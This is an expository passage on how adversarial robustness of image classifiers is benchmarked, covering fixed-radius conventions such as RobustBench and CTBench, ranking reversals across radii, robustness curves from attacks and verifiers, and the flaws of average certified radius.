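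The convention also restricts which networks can enter. A network must have usable gradients, which attacks follow to find harmful changes. It must always give the same output for the same input and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Networks that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being more robust. The rule against random outputs also excludes randomized smoothing, although that method comes with a mathematical guarantee. New entries need a public paper, and the organizers mark a result as unverified if they don't receive the trained network.

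A fixed radius makes progress easy to follow. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ had 99 entries. The network from Mądry and colleagues' paper scored 44.0%, and the leading network scored 73.7%. The two scores are comparable because both use a radius of 8/255, though nobody has shown that this is the right radius.

Seven of the 99 entries are marked as using a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which makes the radius about a tenth of a brightness step smaller. If a network's score falls by five points per step, testing it at the smaller radius would add about half a point. One of the seven ranks 35th with 59.64%, and losing half a point would move it down one place. Keeping these networks in the same ranking therefore does little harm.

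Uncertainty about the attacks matters more. The MeanSparse network scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but another attack lowered its score to 73.1%. A similar correction lowered another network's score from 71.3% to 64.2%. Only one entry, in 92nd place, has a proven figure. Its verified accuracy is 32.24% and its score against attacks is 32.64%, so its true robustness is known to within 0.4 points. RobustBench accepts such networks, but its documentation refers readers interested in verified robustness to other work.

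### CTBench: fixed radii with proofs

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) built a similar benchmark, *CTBENCH*, for certified training. They tested one network architecture on three data sets at the customary ℓ∞ radii, using one verifier, MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected errors in earlier code and tuned every training method systematically. Earlier papers had often copied results for rival methods from publications that used other verifiers and time limits.

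The table compares IBP, the basic method of training with interval bounds, with the best of five other certified training methods. The figures are verified accuracy in percent.

| Data set and radius | IBP, published | Best other method, published | IBP, retuned | Best other method, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.39 | 98.26 | 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.62 | 93.80 | 93.95 |
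| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 63.24 | 55.99 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.44 | 35.28 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 26.09 | 19.82 | 27.73 |

Retuning reduced the best method's lead in all five settings. On MNIST at 0.3, retuned IBP beat its rivals' best published result. The newer methods kept a large lead on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but almost none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. IBP was the worst of the six methods at 2/255 and third at 8/255, where the top five were within 0.3 points of each other. A benchmark with only one of these radii would have misrepresented how much the newer methods had achieved.

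A convention has to specify not only the norm and radius but also whether scores come from attacks or from proofs, because the two can rank networks differently. CTBench includes networks with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of these withstood attacks on 72.4% of images, compared with 67.7% for the network trained with the best certified method. But MN-BaB could not prove the adversarially trained network robust on any of the first ten images, so Mao and colleagues put its verified accuracy at about zero, against 64.4% for the other network.

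The same result shows why one conventional radius would work badly for comparing verifiers, because if MN-BaB proves almost nothing for a network at 2/255, testing weaker tools on that network at the same radius is unlikely to reveal differences between them.

### What a shared radius did not fix

Kaulen and colleagues re-examined certified training in 2026 and found that comparisons could mislead even when papers used the same data set, norm, radius and architecture. One reason is that a paper with one network per method shows only one point on each method's trade-off between ordinary and verified accuracy.

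In CTBench's results for the CROWN-IBP method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the retuned network had a higher verified accuracy than the published one (57.1% versus 54.0%) but classified fewer unaltered images correctly (67.6% versus 71.5%). Whether that is an improvement depends on which accuracy matters more to the user.

Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network from the same method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. To find each front, they automatically searched 300 combinations of settings per method, using quick, incomplete proofs to guide the search. They then evaluated the best networks with α,β-CROWN.

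For nearly all the published results, the search found a network that did better on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of ordinary accuracy over the best earlier results. On TinyImageNet, a newer method, MTL-IBP, gained about two points on both measures. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, all the methods, old and new, performed about equally well. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at that radius had stalled, and that advances in recent years were much smaller than papers had claimed.

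They also followed the field's habit of choosing settings by results on the test images, to be comparable with earlier work. They then checked how much this inflated the results. When they chose the settings on a separate fifth of the training images, the fronts were always worse. Holding back those images may also have left less data for training, which could account for part of the drop.

One of their findings makes fixed-radius benchmarks faster to run. Cutting α,β-CROWN's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. It also reduced total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

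None of these problems came from disagreement about the radius. This kind of comparison requires an agreed radius, but it also requires equal tuning effort and a common way to handle the trade-off.

### Rankings that reverse with the radius

The main objection to using a single radius is that another radius can give the opposite result. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. The table gives each network's robust error, the percentage of test images it misclassified either unaltered or after an attack.

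| ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's robust loss | Wide margins plus adversarial training | Wide margins in several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 54 |
| 4/255 | 99 | 68 | 57 | 63 | 74 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 92 | 73 | 84 | 91 |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, third at 4/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. Wong and Kolter's method goes from third to first over the same range. If both networks' errors rose linearly between 1/255 and 4/255, they would be equal at about 1.9/255, so a benchmark at the customary 2/255 would show them as nearly tied. The figures come from attacks, which can miss counterexamples, but that is unlikely to explain why adversarial training goes from 5 points ahead of Wong and Kolter's method to 19 points behind.

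Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals can happen at any radii. For any two finite sets of radii with no value in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every radius in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every radius in the second.

A small example shows how the construction works. Each input is a single number. Classifier A switches from class 0 to class 1 at −10, and classifier B switches at 10. The data consist of seven points:

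- four points of class 0, two at −11.5 and two at −13.5
- three points of class 1, one at 10.5 and two at 12.5

Both classifiers label every point correctly. At small radii, A can fail only on the class 0 points, which lie 1.5 and 3.5 from its boundary, and B can fail only on the class 1 points, which lie 0.5 and 2.5 from its boundary. For each classifier, the other points are more than 20 from the boundary.

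| Radius | Points that fail for A | Points that fail for B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B |

Adding more points at suitable distances makes the networks switch order as many times as desired, so even results at several radii cannot guarantee the order at the radii in between. But the theorem shows only that such cases exist, and real networks may rarely switch order.

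Results at two radii are sometimes enough to rank two networks at every radius in between, because robust error never falls as the radius grows. In the CIFAR-10 table, Wong and Kolter's network has an error of 73% at 8/255, while the ordinary network has 99% at 4/255. Wong and Kolter's network therefore has the lower error at every radius from 4/255 to 8/255.

A single radius can also distort training. Risse and colleagues found that, for networks trained for a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the robust error changed slope at about 0.1. They interpret this as a possible sign of overfitting to that radius. In an extreme case, training could move the decision boundary to a distance of 0.101 from every image, so that the network was perfectly robust at 0.1 but failed on every image at 0.11. This would be acceptable if the choice of 0.1 were justified, but if the radius is merely customary,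 the score is little guide to robustness against slightly larger changes.

### Reporting the whole curve

Risse and colleagues recommend replacing single radii with robustness curves, which Göpfert and colleagues had introduced. For a classifier f and a given norm, the curve is

r(ε) = P(there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y)

where x is a randomly chosen input, y is its correct class and P is the probability. At a radius of zero the curve equals the ordinary error rate, and it can only rise from there. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which replaces y with f(x) and so counts changed answers instead of wrong ones. It starts at zero for every classifier, which makes it less suitable for comparing networks with different accuracy.

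A fixed-radius benchmark result is a single point on the curve. A RobustBench score estimates 1 − r(8/255), and Kaulen and colleagues studied the trade-off between the curve's height at radius zero and its height at one other radius.

For real networks, r(ε) is usually impossible to calculate exactly. Attacks give a curve that is too low, and a verifier's proofs give one that is too high. Risse and colleagues used attacks, but even these took a lot of computation because the attack has to find the smallest successful change for every image.

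### Critical radii from a verifier

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used complete verifiers to estimate each image's critical radius. They first studied twelve MNIST networks with ordinary training, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and excluding those a network misclassified. The candidate radii ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

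A binary search tests the middle radius, discards half of the range and repeats. This works badly when a query may run for an hour without an answer. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which tests k radii at once. Suppose it is testing 0.03 and 0.06. A proof of robustness at 0.06 also covers 0.03, so the search cancels the query at 0.03 and tests larger radii. A counterexample at 0.03 is also valid at 0.06, so the search cancels the query at 0.06 and tests smaller radii. If the first answer is a proof at 0.03, the search keeps the query at 0.06 running and starts another between the two radii.

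With two queries at a time, the search averaged about 12 queries, 3.5 hours of processor time and 1.9 hours of elapsed time per image. Running eight at a time cut the elapsed time to 1.2 hours but raised the processor time to 7.6 hours. For the 1,147 combinations of network and training image, the two-query search adds up to about 170 days on a single processor core.

The results include two networks whose robustness ranking, based on proofs rather than attacks, reverses as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.012, which König and colleagues used for their main comparison of verifiers, the network "net" was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images, and "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% for "net" and 66% for "relu_4_1024".

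For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant deviation from a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the critical radii follow a bell curve. If that holds, two numbers describe the whole robustness curve for correctly classified images, the median critical radius m and the spread σ of the logarithms. The share of images still robust at radius ε is then

1 − Φ(ln(ε/m)/σ)

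where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It also follows that two such curves with different spreads cross exactly once. For example, suppose network A has m = 0.04 and σ = 0.4, and network B has m = 0.06 and σ = 0.8. Their curves cross at a radius of about 0.027. At 0.012, A is robust on 99.9% of images and B on 98%, and at 0.04, A is robust on 50% and B on 69%. A paper could then report m and σ for each network, and readers could work out the ranking at any radius.

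However, with at most 100 images per network, the test could easily miss moderate deviations. Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues studied did not fit a log-normal distribution, and robustness benchmarks usually compare adversarially trained networks.

### Where the cost becomes too high

Bosman and colleagues then tested larger networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They used α,β-CROWN on graphics processors, again with a limit of one hour per query. The table gives results on test images for three of the architectures. "Gap" is the distance between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample, averaged over images where at least one query succeeded.

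| Network | Training | Images with no answer at any radius | Images with unanswered queries inside the gap | Gap, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 0% | 19% | 0.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | adversarial | 0% | 31% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 22% | 39% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | adversarial | 47% | 51% | 11.7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | ordinary | 0% | 85% | 4.1 |
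| GTSRB, convolutional | adversarial | 0% | 100% | 12.2 |

A gap of about 12 steps is wider than the range from zero to 8/255, so the verifier's results for the adversarially trained traffic-sign network often did not show whether an image's critical radius was well below the usual values or well above them. Bosman and colleagues excluded the convolutional CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks from further analysis.

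Searching for each image's critical radius takes a lot of computation because the search keeps moving toward that radius, where verification is hardest. At one fixed radius, verification is hard only for images whose critical radius is close to it. Curves based on proofs are therefore practical for small networks but not yet for many of the networks that researchers most want to compare.

### Why an average radius is a poor substitute

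A curve is harder to rank than a number, so it is tempting to average the radii. Researchers who study randomized smoothing have done this for years. The method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the correct answer for a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, then the smoothed classifier is provably robust within an ℓ2 radius of

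R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. It equals the area under the curve that shows the share of images proven robust at each radius.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using this metric, mainly because easy images dominate the average. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about 0.7 to its radius, as does raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another, although only the second change turns a wrong answer into a right one.

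They illustrate this with two classes of equal size. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right with p = 1 on half the images and wrong on the rest. The other has p = 0.9 on every image. Nobody can measure p exactly, so the certified radius depends on how many noisy copies the test uses.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, classifier with p = 0.9 |
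|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice, even though the classifiers stay the same. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's average is about 1.9, while the other's average cannot exceed 1.28.

The average radius seems to have influenced research. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from major conferences that proposed customized models for randomized smoothing and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven based that claim on the average radius without improving results at every radius. The leading training methods also did worse on hard images than simple training with noise. Sun and colleagues then deliberately ignored hard images when training networks and reached the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10.

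An average of critical radii from a verifier would have the same flaw. A classifier that always answers "7" is robust at every radius on images of sevens, so its average critical radius is infinite. Its robustness curve would show that it fails on about 90% of MNIST images at every radius, including zero. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the distribution of p, which amounts to reporting the curve instead of its average.

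### What curves leave open

Each curve applies to a single norm and a single set of images, so a benchmark that reports curves must still choose both. Risse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 was reversed at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. The full ℓ∞ curve would not have shown the ℓ2 result.

Curves can also hide differences between images, since two networks with identical curves may fail on different ones. In Bosman and colleagues' study, the critical radii of the same test images on two different networks had an average rank correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean that both networks put the images in the same order.

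Curves showing results at every radius don't always establish which network is more robust. A network whose curve is lower everywhere is more robust at every radius, but if the curves cross, users still have to decide which radii matter. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that some idea of what counts as a small change is still necessary. The benefit of the curves is that users can make this decision themselves after publication.

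The two approaches work well together for ranking networks. One agreed radius gives a main result for large networks with relatively little computation, and a few more agreed radii would reveal many of the cases where the ranking reverses. Full curves are worth the extra computation where verifiers can calculate them with small gaps.

### Curves for comparing verifiers

A robustness curve describes a network, but it can also be adapted to compare verifiers. Researchers can run each verifier on the same network and images, and record the largest radius at which it proves each image robust within a time limit. They can then plot, for each verifier, the share of images proved robust at every radius. Because the network and images are the same, any difference between the curves comes from the verifiers. The share of images that attacks fail to break at each radius is an upper limit for every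 curve.

Recording the largest proven radius avoids having to find the useful range of radii in advance. For the small network from the section on difficulty, that radius is 0.7 with interval bounds and 1.2 with linear bounds.

The measure also increases gradually with computing time. For the larger version with 20 inputs, a verifier that splits the region and uses intervals can prove robustness up to a radius of about 0.94 with 10,000 subproblems, 1.03 with 100,000, and 1.15 with a million. At a fixed radius of 1.1, the same verifier would appear to fail completely with 10,000 or 100,000 subproblems and succeed with a million.

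Elsaleh and colleagues came close to this design when they compared two versions of Marabou by the number of images for which each determined the critical radius. But they counted an image only if the proven radius and the counterexample's radius were within 0.001 of each other. A version that narrowed the gap to 0.002 got no more credit than one that proved nothing. Plotting the largest proven radius would credit both versions for partial progress.

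A benchmark could use existing file formats to test each image at a fixed list of radii, such as 1/255 to 16/255. A proof at one radius would count for all smaller ones, and a counterexample would count for all larger ones. This would also help expose false proofs, because one tool's counterexample at 3/255 contradicts another tool's proof at that radius or any larger one.

The main drawback is again computing time. A binary search over 16 radii takes up to five queries per image. With a five-minute limit per query, 100 images could take almost 42 hours, compared with a little over eight at one radius. The yearly competition limits each benchmark to six hours, enough for only 14 images. Reducing the query limit to one minute would allow 72, but would favor verifiers that are fast on easy problems over those that eventually solve harder ones.
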